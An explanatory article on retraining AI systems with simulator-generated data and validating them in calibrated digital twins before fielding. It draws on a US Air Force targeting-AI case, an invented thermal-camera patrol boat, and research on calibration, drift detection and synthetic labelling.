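# Retraining AI on Simulated Data and Validating It in a Digital Twin Before Fielding

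## What the method is and when it is used

Developers can repair an AI system, or adapt it to new surroundings, without first collecting a large new set of real recordings. They generate training data in a simulator, retrain the system on those data, and test it in a digital twin, a virtual model of a particular real system that its operators keep up to date with measurements from that system. If the retrained system then does well in a small number of real trials, it goes into operational use, a step that defence engineers call fielding. Researchers have tried parts of this process on drones, robot arms, wireless networks, factory equipment and self-driving cars. It is useful when real data are scarce, or slow or dangerous to collect. Its weak point is the simulator, because a system trained and tested in an inaccurate simulation can pass every test and still fail in real use.

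A US Air Force experiment from 2021 illustrates the kind of failure that the method should catch. An experimental target-recognition program performed well when its input came from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile from a slanting angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Its accuracy on this data was "maybe about 25 percent", said Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The 90% was the program's confidence in its own answers, not its measured accuracy, so an operator who relied on the confidence score would have had no warning that most of the answers were wrong.

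This is one officer's spoken account, and it doesn't give the number of test images or an exact score for the good conditions. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the account doesn't show which change hurt performance. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. The researcher and former Navy aviator Missy Cummings calls such systems brittle, meaning that they cannot cope with conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions, often because the training images came mostly from one kind of sensor or one vantage point.

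The usual remedy is to collect more data. Defense One notes that driverless-car researchers can go out and do this, but pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles from many angles are hard to get. A simulator can produce images of a virtual missile from any angle and with any virtual sensor. If the developers had tested their program on simulated overhead views, they might have seen the drop earlier, provided the simulated images resembled what the second sensor recorded.

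This kind of scarcity is common well outside targeting. *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (Liu and David, 2025) covers 22 studies that used digital twins to train AI. Half dealt with communication networks, mostly wireless ones, and six with robots or automated vehicles. The problems were all highly complex, with few real observations. In defence, some tests also cannot take place at all. In *Digital Twin*, a consensus article from the military test community, Banerjee, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2024) expect that cost, safety, secrecy, ethics and environmental limits will often rule out comprehensive live testing of future systems. The US Department of War has since made simulation the subject of one of its seven "Pace-Setting Projects", Ender's Foundry, which aims to speed up AI-enabled simulation and the feedback between simulation, development and operations.

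### The loop, on an invented patrol boat

Suppose a port authority runs a patrol boat with a camera on its mast. A model detects small craft (kayaks, inflatables, jet skis, wooden fishing boats) in the video and marks them on a screen for the officer at the helm. The developers trained the model on 40,000 labelled images from a daylight colour camera. The authority has now replaced that camera with a thermal one, which registers heat instead of visible light, and mounted it higher, so it looks down on the water more steeply. The only thermal footage is a few hours from two calm evenings. There is no footage of a kayak in heavy rain at night, and nobody wants to send a kayaker out to get it.

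For this boat the whole process would run as follows.

1. Notice a failure or a change. The crew might report missed kayaks; here the authority already knows that it has changed the camera.
2. Update the twin. Engineers replace the virtual daylight camera with a virtual thermal one at the new height, and adjust its settings until its images match real footage (calibration).
3. Generate data. The simulator produces thermal images of small craft in many kinds of weather, traffic and light. It also produces the labels, since it placed every craft in the scene.
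4. Retrain the detection model on the new images, together with whatever real ones exist.
5. Test the retrained model in the twin, on simulated patrols that played no part in its training.
6. Run limited real trials. The crew takes the boat out among a few hired craft, in conditions that safety allows.
7. Field the model, if the person responsible for the boat accepts the evidence.
8. Monitor it. Crew and engineers log misses and false alarms and watch for drift, meaning changes in the boat or the harbour that make the model or the twin less accurate. A new problem sends them back to the beginning.

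In practice the team will also return to earlier steps. A bad result in the twin may mean that the detection model is poor or that the twin simulates rain inaccurately, and the two faults need different repairs. The real trials test the twin as well as the model, because engineers can recreate each trial in the twin afterwards and check whether the result is the same.

The 2025 survey gives the most explicit published account of the training part of this loop, in a framework that *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) presents again in textbook form. The AI component sends the twin a query, and the twin returns simulated data. An image detector may need only one query, which returns a large batch. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, small queries and responses go back and forth constantly. The twin also observes the physical system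 and uses the real data it receives to update its own model. It may take whatever the sensors deliver, or it may experiment. For example, if the patrol boat's simulator has no data on how a wet rubber dinghy looks to a thermal camera, engineers can tow one past the boat and record it. This gives them far less data than a month of routine footage, but it is the data they lack.

In the framework's last interactions, the trained AI controls the physical system, either from the twin or from a copy installed on the system itself. None of the framework's seven interactions is a test of the trained AI or a decision to field it. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins* (Zech and David, 2026) treats testing as a separate use of a twin, in which developers stress an AI model under simulated conditions before deployment. A team that adopts only the training framework therefore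 still has to design the tests and decide how their results will determine whether the AI is fielded.

### Simulation, synthetic data and digital twin

A simulator is a program that encodes how a system behaves, including any randomness. A simulation is a run of that program, and its output, called a trace, records what the simulated system did. Traces can serve as training data, in which case they are a form of synthetic data. Synthetic data is training or test data that a simulator or generative model produces, rather than data that an instrument records in the world.

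Liu and David's chapter compares several ways to make synthetic data that are simpler than simulation. An expert can fill in missing values by hand, but this is slow and hard to repeat. An equation of motion is repeatable, but it gives the same answer every time, and training needs variety. Drawing samples from a statistical distribution adds variety while preserving the statistical properties of an existing dataset. The chapter favours simulation because it is systematic and also produces diverse data. That diversity is limited because a trace can contain only what somebody built into the simulator or let it learn. For example, if no one has modelled the streak of disturbed water that a motorboat leaves on a thermal image, the patrol boat's detection model will not be trained on one before it is used at sea.

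The term "digital twin" emerged at NASA around 2010, after the practice had begun, for a simulation that would use one particular flying vehicle's sensor readings and maintenance history to mirror its life. The definition that the National Academies adopted in *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) is broader. It describes a twin as a model that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a natural, engineered or social system, takes in data from that system as it changes, can predict, and informs decisions. Banerjee and colleagues argue that an ordinary model represents a type of ship or aircraft, while a twin represents an individual ship or aircraft. For example, a general patrol-boat simulator would give the camera its nominal height and angle, while a twin of the port authority's boat would include the two-degree bend in that boat's camera bracket.

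*Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses a car to explain a common way of classifying such models, by the data links between the model and the real thing. A design drawing on a computer is a digital model because it has no automatic link to any car on the road. A dashboard that displays speed and mileage is a digital shadow because it follows the car automatically but changes nothing in it. In a digital twin, data also flow back automatically, so a change in the virtual object changes the real one.

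Sources disagree on whether the return path has to be automatic, and the patrol boat is a borderline case. The port authority would not want software to install a new detection model on a boat at sea without anyone's approval, so an engineer reads the results from the twin, a manager signs off, and someone carries the update aboard. Under the strict classification, which requires an automatic return path, the virtual boat is only a digital shadow. The National Academies would call it a twin, because their definition allows the return flow to pass through people, and Liu and David's survey has intermediate classes for twins that humans supervise or act for. The broader definition seems better for retraining and testing, because they mainly need the twin to receive measurements that keep it similar to the boat in its current state, and human approval of updates is a safeguard.

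Many so-called twins lack the inward flow of data from the real system. Liu and David's *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (2026) quotes the chip company Nvidia's definition of digital twins as virtual representations that enterprises use to design, simulate and operate their physical counterparts. A plain simulator can meet that definition because it requires no data link. Research papers are not much stricter. Of the 22 studies in the 2025 survey, nine used a simulator with no mechanism for updates from the real system, eleven updated it automatically and two updated it on demand. The survey nevertheless classes 19 of the 22 as digital twins, and comparing its tables shows that seven of those 19 had no updates. The survey had already excluded papers in which the twin was unclear, so the proportion without updates may well be higher in the wider literature. This matters a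 good deal when a system is retrained because its surroundings have changed, since a simulator without updates still represents the surroundings from before the change.

De Domenico, d'Andrea and colleagues (2026) argue in *A digital twin should make a risky claim* (*Nature Physics*) that "digital twin" is losing its scientific meaning as it spreads. They would reserve the term for a computational model that scientists can update, test against intervention and show to fail. An intervention is a deliberate change to the system. The patrol boat's twin might reproduce last Tuesday's footage perfectly and still be of little use, because engineers adjusted it until it did. If the twin predicts that tilting the camera down by five degrees will shorten the range at which the crew can detect a kayak by 200 metres, the crew can tilt the camera and measure the change. A correct prediction would then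 count as evidence for the twin, because the measurement could have shown it to be wrong.

*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar idea. It describes twins as models that predict how a real process will respond to interventions, and it treats assessing their accuracy as a problem of causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates what an action causes from what merely accompanies it. Sorting twins by their data links leaves out the accuracy that both papers require, because data can flow in both directions between a boat and an inaccurate model of it.

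### Three meanings of "validation"

Engineers who say that they have "validated" an AI system in simulation may mean any of three activities, depending on their training.

While building a model, machine-learning developers set aside part of their data, called the validation set, to choose between versions of the model or set its thresholds. For the patrol boat, they might use held-out thermal images to decide how confident the model must be before it marks a craft. Because the developers keep the version that scores best on those images, its score tends to overstate its performance. A fair estimate needs an independent test set that the developers have never seen or used for training or tuning.

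In systems engineering, validation means checking that the finished system serves its purpose. The port authority needs the officer to learn of a kayak early enough to avoid it. A model could find 95% of the craft in a set of images and still fail this check if the 5% it misses are the low, cold, slow ones straight ahead. Zech and David have this kind of check in mind when they propose using digital twins to verify and validate AI models.

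Simulation specialists apply the word "validation" to the simulator. The National Academies define it as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". They distinguish it from verification, which means checking whether the program solves its equations correctly. By this definition, accuracy is a matter of degree and is judged for a particular use. A twin may be accurate enough for comparing two camera angles but too crude for estimating how many kayaks the crew will miss in rain.

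Tuning the model, testing the system, and checking the twin against reality are separate activities, but a system test inside the twin depends on how well the twin matches reality. If the twin shows wet rubber as warmer than it is, the detection model will find every simulated dinghy, and the result will be poor evidence of how well it detects real ones. Banerjee and colleagues therefore argue that a twin must itself pass verification, validation and accreditation (an official decision that a simulation is acceptable for one stated use) before defence testers use it. They also want numerical estimates of the twin's error, so that testers can judge how far to trust it in conditions where nobody has compared it with the real system.

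The National Academies point out that a twin may need continual validation, because new sensors, new data sources and changes in the physical system can each affect an earlier validation. On the patrol boat, the engineers had compared the old twin with daylight footage from the old camera height. That comparison does not show whether simulated heat images are accurate, so they have to check the twin again before they can rely on any test that the new detection model passes in it.

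## Building the twin and matching it to the real system

To give the virtual patrol boat a thermal camera, the port authority's engineers have to model how warm each surface is, how its heat reaches the lens, how the sensor turns that heat into pixels, and which craft are on the water. A thermal image depends on all four, so an error in any of the models ends up in the training images.

### The parts of a twin

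Geometry covers the shapes and positions of objects in the scene, which for the boat include the mast, the quay walls and the small craft. Materials cover the properties of their surfaces, such as how strongly rubber, wood and wet fibreglass give off heat. Engineers can scan shapes with a camera or a laser, but material properties take more work because a scan doesn't show them.

The physics consists of the equations that govern heat, motion or radio waves in that scene, and every simulator leaves some of it out. The radio simulator in *Learning Radio Environments by Differentiable Ray Tracing* (Hoydis, Aït Aoudia and colleagues, 2023) traces waves through a limited number of reflections and at most one bend around an edge, and it leaves out refraction. These shortcuts save computing time, which can be a constraint. *OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) presents a twin of a mobile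 network that checks control programs before they act on the real network. Simulating eight seconds of a network with six users took about two minutes.

A sensor model converts the simulated heat or radio waves into the data that the AI would receive, with the blur, noise and distortion of the real instrument. Zurn and Arndt (2023), in *Using Digital Twins to Tame the Testing of AI/ML Systems*, consider an aircraft receiver that identifies hostile radars. Its analogue input stage is a chain of amplifiers, filters and mixers, whose noise and distortion affect all later processing. Crude models don't reproduce these effects, so a twin that uses such models may mispredict the receiver's performance.

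The twin also needs the kayakers, ferries and jet skis around the patrol boat, and the hostile radars and ordinary background transmitters around the aircraft. A scenario script moves all of these actors and must give them plausible reactions. A kayaker who sees a patrol boat coming will usually turn away, so if a simulated kayaker paddles straight on, the camera gets a different view than it usually would on the water.

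The twin also has to reproduce the AI's own software and the computer it runs on. Suppose a kayak is visible between two waves for a fifth of a second. An office workstation that processes 30 frames a second has six chances to detect it, while a boat computer that processes four frames a second has one at most. A test on the workstation would therefore overstate how well the model performs on the boat. Digital components are easier to copy than analogue ones, but Zurn and Arndt still list clock synchronisation, signal delays and embedded processors as difficulties.

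The last part is the data link, which brings in measurements from the real system. These should show what the system did, which may differ from what its software reported. On their testbed, Zhang and colleagues found a base station that acknowledged a control command as successful although its scheduler, the component that shares out radio capacity, had not changed. A twin that relied on the acknowledgement would have simulated a network state that never existed. They now confirm each action at the scheduler.

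### Calibration

Some of the numbers in these models come from a data sheet, but others are unknown, such as the heat that a wet dinghy gives off. Calibration sets the unknown numbers by comparing the simulator's output with real measurements:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d\big(y_i,\; s(x_i, \theta)\big)$$

Here θ is the set of unknown parameters. For measurement *i*, *x* describes the conditions (say, the distance to the craft and the air temperature), *y* is what the real camera recorded, and *s* is what the simulator produces under the same conditions. The function *d* measures the difference between *y* and *s*, and the formula gives the parameters that minimize its average. In practice, a program guesses the parameters, runs the simulator, compares its output with the real recordings, adjusts the guess and repeats until the match stops improving.

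To measure the distance between simulated and real thermal images taken at sea, the engineers should compare the contrast between a hull and the water around it, or the amount of noise in an empty patch of sea. Comparing the images pixel by pixel would be useless, since the simulated waves never fall in the same places as the real ones.

Wireless engineers have taken this method furthest. *How to Bridge the Sim-to-Real Gap in Digital Twin-Aided Telecommunication Networks* (Ruah, Sifaou and colleagues, 2025) reviews twins that use ray tracing, which simulates radio waves as rays that bounce off walls and other objects between transmitter and receiver. The operator places a few test transmitters and receivers in the real network and records how the signals arrive. The simulator predicts the same signals from a 3D model of the place and a guess at its materials. Calibration then adjusts the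 guess to bring the predictions closer to the measurements.

Older methods measured the materials object by object, fitted overall statistics such as signal loss, or matched individual rays to measured ones. Hoydis and colleagues made the whole simulator differentiable, so a program can compute how a small change in each material property would change the error. The program can then adjust thousands of properties at once to reduce that error, as in neural network training. The team tested the method on synthetic data and real indoor measurements.

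Adjusting the materials can't correct a wrong shape, however. At 28 GHz, which some 5G networks use, a radio wave is about 11 millimetres long. If the twin places a wall three millimetres too far back, a wave that bounces straight off it travels about six millimetres, or half a wavelength, too far, and two signals that reinforce each other in reality nearly cancel out in the twin. Ruah and colleagues describe a street canyon with one misplaced wall, where calibration that ignored the resulting timing errors predicted power poorly at any measurement bandwidth. A better method alternates between estimating the timing error on each path and refitting the materials with that error removed.

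Lu, Cao and colleagues (2026) dealt with bad geometry differently in *mmDiff*. They scanned a laboratory with an iPad, which produced a 3D model with holes and bumpy surfaces. A simulator that treats walls as perfect mirrors sends rays in the wrong direction from every bump, so they replaced the mirror reflection with a narrow spread of directions. They measured a real 28 GHz signal at 29 positions, calibrated on 23 and tested on the other six. The average error was 4.60 decibels, or about a factor of three in received power, compared with 15.11 decibels, or a factor of 32, for the earlier differentiable method. Six positions in one room is a small test, but none of them was used for calibration, so the improvement can't come from fitting them.

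### Parameters that fit equally well

A twin can fit the data well even when its parameters are wrong. Suppose the contrast of a dinghy in the boat's thermal image equals the camera's gain (grey levels per degree) multiplied by how many degrees warmer the rubber is than the water. The only footage is from two calm evenings, when the measured contrast was 40 grey levels. A gain of 10 with a difference of 4 degrees fits perfectly, and so does a gain of 20 with a difference of 2 degrees.

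If rain cools the rubber by 1.5 degrees and doesn't change the water's temperature, the twin with the gain of 10 predicts a contrast of 10 × 2.5 = 25 grey levels, and the twin with the gain of 20 predicts 20 × 0.5 = 10. If the detection model needs 15 levels to find a dinghy, it finds this one in the first twin and misses it in the second, although both twins matched every real image equally well.

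The engineers can measure the gain directly by pointing the camera at a panel heated to exactly 5 degrees above its surroundings. If the panel's contrast is 60 levels, the gain is 12, the dinghy was about 3.3 degrees warmer than the water, and the predicted contrast in rain is 22. More footage from calm evenings won't help, because it only gives a more precise measurement of the gain multiplied by the temperature difference.

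Zhang and colleagues measured how common this problem is in their network twin. They used simulated networks whose true settings they knew, and searched for settings that reproduced the observed traffic statistics. The search reduced the mismatch in those statistics from 18.9% to 10.3%, but only about four of the eleven continuous parameters moved towards their true values, and the rest moved away. Some parameters clearly affected the statistics, and a separate estimator recovered two of these well, with average errors of 4.4% for packet size and 10.8% for bandwidth. Its average error for the size of the data buffer was 147%. The buffer never came close to filling up in these runs, so its maximum size had no visible effect. If traffic did fill the buffer, its size would matter and the twin could be badly wrong.

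Wrong parameters are sometimes acceptable. *Sionna RT* (2023), which introduced the ray tracer that Hoydis and colleagues used, states that calibration need not find the correct material properties, only the ones that best predict the measured signals. That is reasonable if the twin will only make predictions for conditions like those of the measurements. But a team that retrains an AI for new conditions is using the twin outside its calibration data, where the true values matter. Zhang and colleagues avoid depending on the true values by continually comparing predictions with what the network then does. They can do this because a network reports its state every second or so. A patrol boat may not provide that feedback, since its crew may never learn that they passed a kayak in the dark.

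The same difficulty affects attempts to explain a mismatch. In *Digital Twin Technologies in Predictive Maintenance*, Ma, Flanigan and Bergés (2025) attribute the gap between a bridge and its twin to sensor drift, changes in the environment and human interaction, and model the three as independent random errors. This gives engineers a useful list of things to check, but if they have only the difference between a real sensor and a virtual one, they see only the sum of the three errors, which many combinations could produce. To separate the errors they would need another measurement, such as one from a freshly calibrated sensor beside the old one. The case study doesn't show how well the separation works in practice, because its "real" readings were simulated readings with added noise.

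### Keeping a range of plausible twins

When the data leave several answers open, the engineers can keep all of them. The Bayesian version of calibration assigns a probability to every setting of the parameters instead of choosing one:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \;\propto\; p(D \mid \theta)\; p(\theta)$$

The prior, *p(θ)*, represents which parameter values the engineers thought plausible before they saw the measurements *D*. The term *p(D | θ)* is high for parameter values that would probably make the simulator produce those measurements. Their product, scaled so that the probabilities add to one, is the posterior. To make a prediction, a program draws many parameter settings from the posterior, runs the simulator with each, and reports the spread of the results.

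Suppose the camera's data sheet gives only a range for the gain, from 8 to 25. Every gain in that range fits the calm evenings when paired with the temperature difference that brings the contrast to 40. Across these pairs, the predicted contrast in rain ranges from 28 levels down to 2.5. The engineers therefore don't know whether the model will find a dinghy in rain, and they should measure the gain before generating a hundred thousand rainy images.

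Ruah and colleagues show how to use such a range in training. In their simulated network, four devices share a channel to one base station, and nobody knows exactly how much their transmissions interfere. The usual approach is to pick the most probable level of interference and train the devices' sharing protocol in that one twin. The Bayesian approach is to train it across several sampled twins, which produced a better protocol when calibration data were scarce. This approach requires more computation, and the result depends on a sensible prior.

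The range of predictions also depends on the simulator. If its code leaves out water droplets on the lens, every sampled twin lacks them, and the range will be too narrow. Ruah and colleagues address the error that remains after calibration by correcting the training loss during retraining.

### A twin joined to real hardware

Some parts of a system are so hard to model that it may be better to use the real hardware. Zurn, Arndt and Jeremy Werner, then chief scientist of the Pentagon's test office, propose this for electronic warfare in a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School's 2023 acquisition symposium. Their "hybrid twin" joins a digital twin to a hardware testbed and adds a procedure for checking one against the other.

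The receiver in the example conventionally identifies a radar by looking up its pulses in a table. This fails when an opponent transmits a waveform that isn't in the table, so designers would add a neural network that classifies waveforms by their general features. That network needs retraining whenever opponents change their signals. Retraining on hardware is slow because hardware can't run faster than real time. A digital twin may be able to, but the analogue input stage is a problem for it.

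In the hybrid twin, a simulated flight past hostile radars produces labelled digital signals, with the delays, echoes and frequency shifts they would pick up on the way. The engineers feed these signals into the digital twin and record what reaches the input of the neural network. They train the network on the recordings, at high speed and separately from the rest of the receiver. They then install the trained network in the real receiver on the bench and test it with real radio signals. Finally, they test the complete receiver, both as a digital twin and as hardware, because a component that works alone may fail when it depends on the output of another. If several components use AI, the engineers have to train those nearest the input first.

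The digital branch skips the analogue input stage because Zurn and Arndt doubt that anyone can model it accurately enough. The training signals would therefore lack the distortions that stage introduces. Zurn and Arndt suggest adding similar distortions artificially, but expect difficulties with that too. The effects of this omission should show up in the bench test.

To check the twin, engineers would generate the same scenario twice, once with real radio equipment and once digitally, and compare the signals. Later they would record signals at the receiver's input during flights over a test range, along with the aircraft's position and the state of each threat radar. They would then replay the recordings through the hybrid twin to see whether it reacts as the receiver did in the air.

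The proposal is a design for an invented receiver, with no experimental results. A receiver is a fairly easy case because it only listens. A jammer changes what the enemy radar does next, so its twin would also have to simulate the radar's response correctly. The proposal also reports that some people in the field would rather spend the money on better operational tests, and concedes that digital simulation "has been overhyped in the past".

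### What teams have built

In 2022 digital twins were still rare in American weapons testing. According to a memo that year from the Pentagon's test office, which Zurn and Arndt cite, about 7% of the programmes under its oversight had built a twin or planned to. Most of the programmes that reported using one did so in the contractor's own tests during development. None had used one for operational testing, in which military users try a system under realistic conditions. Operational testing requires formal validation of a model, which Zurn and Arndt distinguish from the everyday comparisons that a developer makes.

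Civilian research offered more examples of digital twins, but not much more evidence that they matched reality. Of the 22 studies in Liu and David's survey, 18 used reinforcement learning. Fourteen built a virtual environment in which an AI could practise, including one that trained an underwater robot arm and another that taught drones to fly as a flock. The other eight generated or labelled datasets. Across all 22, seven used models of networks, five used physics and five used 3D geometry, with some combining these. Liu and David could not determine what kind of simulation model five of the studies used.

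Liu and David found that the studies paid little attention to whether the trained AI would work outside the simulator. They list only two that used calibration to make an inaccurate twin more faithful. On the survey's scale for clarity, the studies scored 91% for describing their AI methods but 45% for describing their simulation methods. None published its data or code in a form that would let others repeat the work. The search ended in mid-2024 and so missed newer projects such as *OpenTwin*. Even so, the poor descriptions of simulation methods make this literature harder to rely on, because the accuracy of the training data depends on those methods.

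### When the twin goes out of date

Some changes in the real system are easier to carry over into the twin than others. Recalibration can account for the salt that slowly builds up on the patrol boat's camera window and lowers the contrast. But if the harbour gets a new pontoon or people take up electric surfboards, someone has to add models of them to the simulator. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) makes the same point about robots, whose twins may need remodelling or reprogramming after a change in the workspace.

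The engineers could update the twin on a schedule or only when they detect drift. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) groups drift detection methods into those that track the twin's prediction errors and those that track the distribution of the data. Error-based methods can be late to detect gradual change because the errors may not grow at first. Distribution-based methods may detect it sooner, but they also react to harmless changes.

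Frequent checking creates a statistical problem of its own. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has that chance each time somebody looks, and a twin that checks itself every second looks very often. Zhang and colleagues simulated 5,000 readings without any drift. An ordinary test, checked at every reading, raised a false alarm in 51% of the runs. Their own detector did so in 2.3%. It keeps a running score *E*, which starts at 1 and changes with each reading:

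$$E_{\text{new}} = E_{\text{old}} \times e^{\,\delta z - \delta^2/2}$$

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the mismatch between twin and network exceeds its normal level, and δ is the shift size the detector is designed to catch. With δ = 1, a normal reading (*z* = 0) multiplies the score by 0.61, and a reading two standard deviations above normal (*z* = 2) multiplies it by about 4.5. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate the operator accepts. For α = 0.001 the threshold is 1,000, and five readings of *z* = 2 in a row are enough to pass it. The full detector averages the scores for several values of δ because the size of a shift isn't known in advance. The guarantee holds if large upward jumps are rare while nothing has changed.

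After an alarm, the system re-estimates the network's settings from recent measurements, restarts the simulator with the new settings, and resets the detector. The team tested this on a working 5G software stack with a simulated radio channel, changing the traffic midway through eight of the twenty runs. The detector caught five of these changes and an unplanned failure of a traffic source, in each case one reading after the start. It raised no alarm for the other three changes. One came while the twin was already resynchronising, and in the other two a simpler correction, which continually adjusts the twin's outputs, was enough to handle the change. The team estimates that the twin would be less accurate than usual 16% to 19% of the time.

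Resynchronising also requires control over which data are used to calibrate the twin. *Darpan* (2026), a framework for twins of distributed computing systems, calibrates the twin only from the record of the physical system. The twin makes each prediction before the real result arrives, and the result then updates later predictions but never alters the earlier one. Events from simulated runs do not reach the calibrator, because the twin could otherwise gradually fit itself to its own output.

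*Test and Evaluation of AI/ML Enhanced Digital Twin* (2025) uses a rule that accepts a new measurement only if it is less uncertain than the twin's own prediction. This protects the twin from noisy sensors, but it can backfire when the twin has just gone out of date. The twin's stated uncertainty is still low, so the rule may reject the measurements that would correct it. The paper's twin of a small satellite's frame had a stated uncertainty of 2.14% after calibration. At the load where the frame reaches its failure threshold, the twin predicted a bend of 0.0704 millimetres, and the measured value was 0.0735. The paper gives the error as 0.14%, but these figures make it about 4%, or twice the stated uncertainty.

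An alarm doesn't necessarily mean the twin has become unfit for its task. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) treats detected drift as a reason to validate the twin again and then decide whether to change it. A sunny week that doubles the number of kayaks in the harbour changes the statistics of the footage, but the virtual camera remains as accurate as before. Salt on the window does make the virtual camera inaccurate. If the engineers recalibrate, they need to check the new version against fresh footage that they kept out of the fitting. They also have to repeat the detection model's tests, because the earlier ones simulated a clean window.

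## Generating the synthetic training data

The engineers can use the twin to make training images once it matches the patrol boat's new thermal camera. Each image starts as a scenario description, a short list of settings: one kayak, 140 metres away, crossing from left to right, heavy rain, eleven at night, waves half a metre high. The simulator uses the list to put a 3D kayak and paddler on a moving sea, give every surface a temperature, and place the virtual camera at mast height. Then it calculates how much heat reaches each pixel through the rain and adds the blur and noise of the real sensor.

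The label comes from the same scene. The simulator has the kayak's position and shape in memory, so it can label the image without anyone drawing a box by hand. It projects the kayak's outline onto the image and stores the smallest box that fits around it, together with the word "kayak".

Shahbaz and Agarwal (2025), in *High-Fidelity Digital Twins for Bridging the Sim2Real Gap in LiDAR-Based ITS Perception*, followed similar steps for a roadside lidar, a sensor that fires laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a cloud of 3D points. They removed debris, such as blobs left by passing traffic, from a 3D satellite-map model of a road junction. They then added lanes from a public map and loaded everything into CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A script filled the roads with random traffic in roughly the real mix of vehicles. Virtual sensors with the range, resolution and position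 of the real ones scanned the junction, and the program saved each scan with a 3D box around every vehicle. To locate the real sensors, Shahbaz and Agarwal needed only one unlabelled real scan, because a spinning laser leaves rings of points on the ground around it.

### Exact labels and their limits

Labelling by hand is slow and expensive. Shahbaz and Agarwal (2025) estimate in *UrbanTwin* that a commercial service would charge about $15,000 to label 10,000 lidar scans. Labelling LUMPI, the real dataset from a junction that UrbanTwin simulates, took 555 hours of expert time. People also disagree about where a half-hidden car ends, while a simulator computes the bounding box from the geometry.

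A label can correctly describe the simulated scene but not match what the sensor records. CARLA provides the position of every vehicle, including a car that a truck hides completely. A box around that car would train the model to report a car where the image shows only a truck. *nuCarla* (2025), a driving dataset, avoids this with an extra virtual camera that gives every object its own pixel value. The dataset keeps a vehicle's label only if the vehicle's value appears in at least one of the six camera views.

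The filter can also wrongly remove the labels of visible objects. Some datasets drop the label of every object that the virtual lidar doesn't hit, but lidar points thin out with distance and can miss a car that is visible to the camera. *Improve bounding box in Carla Simulator* (2025) shows a visible object that lost its bounding box this way. A model trained on such data would learn to treat these objects as background. *FogDrive* (2026) measured the problem in its own lidar-based filter, using 8,096 images and a separate virtual camera that labels each pixel directly. Within about 40 metres, at least 99% of the visible vehicles had a label. Over all distances, 87.8% did, and nearly all the unlabelled vehicles were far away.

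Other datasets record how visible each object is. *SimBEV2X* (2026) counts the lidar and radar points inside each box and grades the object as easy, moderate or hard to detect from that count and its distance. *LychSim* (2026) stores the proportion of each object that is hidden or outside the picture. With such a record, developers can set the visibility cut-off for labelling later. On the patrol boat, the engineers might decide to label a kayaker with only their head showing above a wave, because the officer at the helm would want to know about them.

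A simulator's exact boxes can also differ from the boxes that people draw. Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector*, trained detectors on Shahbaz and Agarwal's twins and tested them on real scans. The twins' boxes fitted more tightly than the human ones, and a human box for a bicycle includes the rider. A detector that reproduced the twins' boxes perfectly would therefore have lost points on the real test. The real labels had faults too. In one set of real scans, which Chen and Kuo had cropped and thinned to match the test, 21% of the car labels and 36% of the truck labels contained no lidar points, so no detector could have found those vehicles.

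### Rendering with written physics

CARLA and the patrol boat's simulator both render scenes from equations that programmers wrote and objects that artists built. The engineers can vary anything that has a model, and they can change one thing while keeping the rest the same. For example, they can render the same kayak in the same place with and without rain, which they can't do with real recordings.

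Most of the effort goes into building the objects and their materials, although Liu and David note that game engines and public libraries of 3D models have made this easier. More detailed physics also takes more computing time per image.

The errors come from whatever the programmers left out or simplified. Manivasagam and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Zero Domain Gap* that the realism of simulated lidar depends strongly on motion blur and on multiple echoes, which occur when one pulse reflects off more than one surface. Simple lidar models simulate neither. Stock scenery also causes errors. Shahbaz and Agarwal cite an earlier test in which detectors trained on CARLA data lost 68% of their accuracy on real driving scans. Their own twins contain no pedestrians because they judged CARLA's human figures too unrealistic for lidar. They also simulated only clear weather.

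### Domain randomization

Engineers who don't know the right settings for a simulator can vary them widely during training. Chen and Kuo trace this method, domain randomization, to a 2017 robotics paper by Tobin, Fong and colleagues, and describe its aim as making real data look "like one more variation". Liu and David distinguish visual randomization, which changes lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomization, which changes properties such as mass and friction. OpenAI used dynamics randomization to train a robotic hand in simulation, varying the size, mass and friction of the objects, and the learned skills carried over to a physical hand.

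Randomizing the settings takes almost no effort, but the model needs more examples to cover them all, and it may do worse in ordinary conditions because it must also handle conditions that never occur. Randomization also can't add an effect that the simulator lacks, such as water droplets on the lens.

The patrol boat's calm-evening footage fits any camera gain from 8 to 25, as long as the temperature difference falls from 5 degrees to 1.6 as the gain rises. If the engineers draw the two numbers independently, the simulated contrast on a calm evening ranges from about 13 levels to 125, instead of staying at the measured 40, and most of the training images don't match the footage. They should draw pairs that give a contrast of 40 levels and then add the rain.

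Chen and Kuo used narrow randomization to address two known differences between the simulated and real data. The real ground was at a different height from the simulated ground, so they moved whole scenes up or down by random amounts of less than a metre. They also randomly deleted up to 70% of the points from distant vehicles. Training with both changes raised the truck score of each of four truck detectors on the real test by 0.007 to 0.057, on a scale from 0 to 1.

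### Reconstruction of recorded scenes

Engineers can record a real harbour and have a program reconstruct it, instead of building a virtual one by hand. The program starts with images taken from known positions and adjusts a 3D representation until it reproduces them. In neural rendering, the representation is a neural network that gives the colour and density at any point in space. In Gaussian splatting, it is a very large number of soft, coloured blobs. Either can then produce views from positions where no camera stood. The survey *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes versions that also generate lidar scans.

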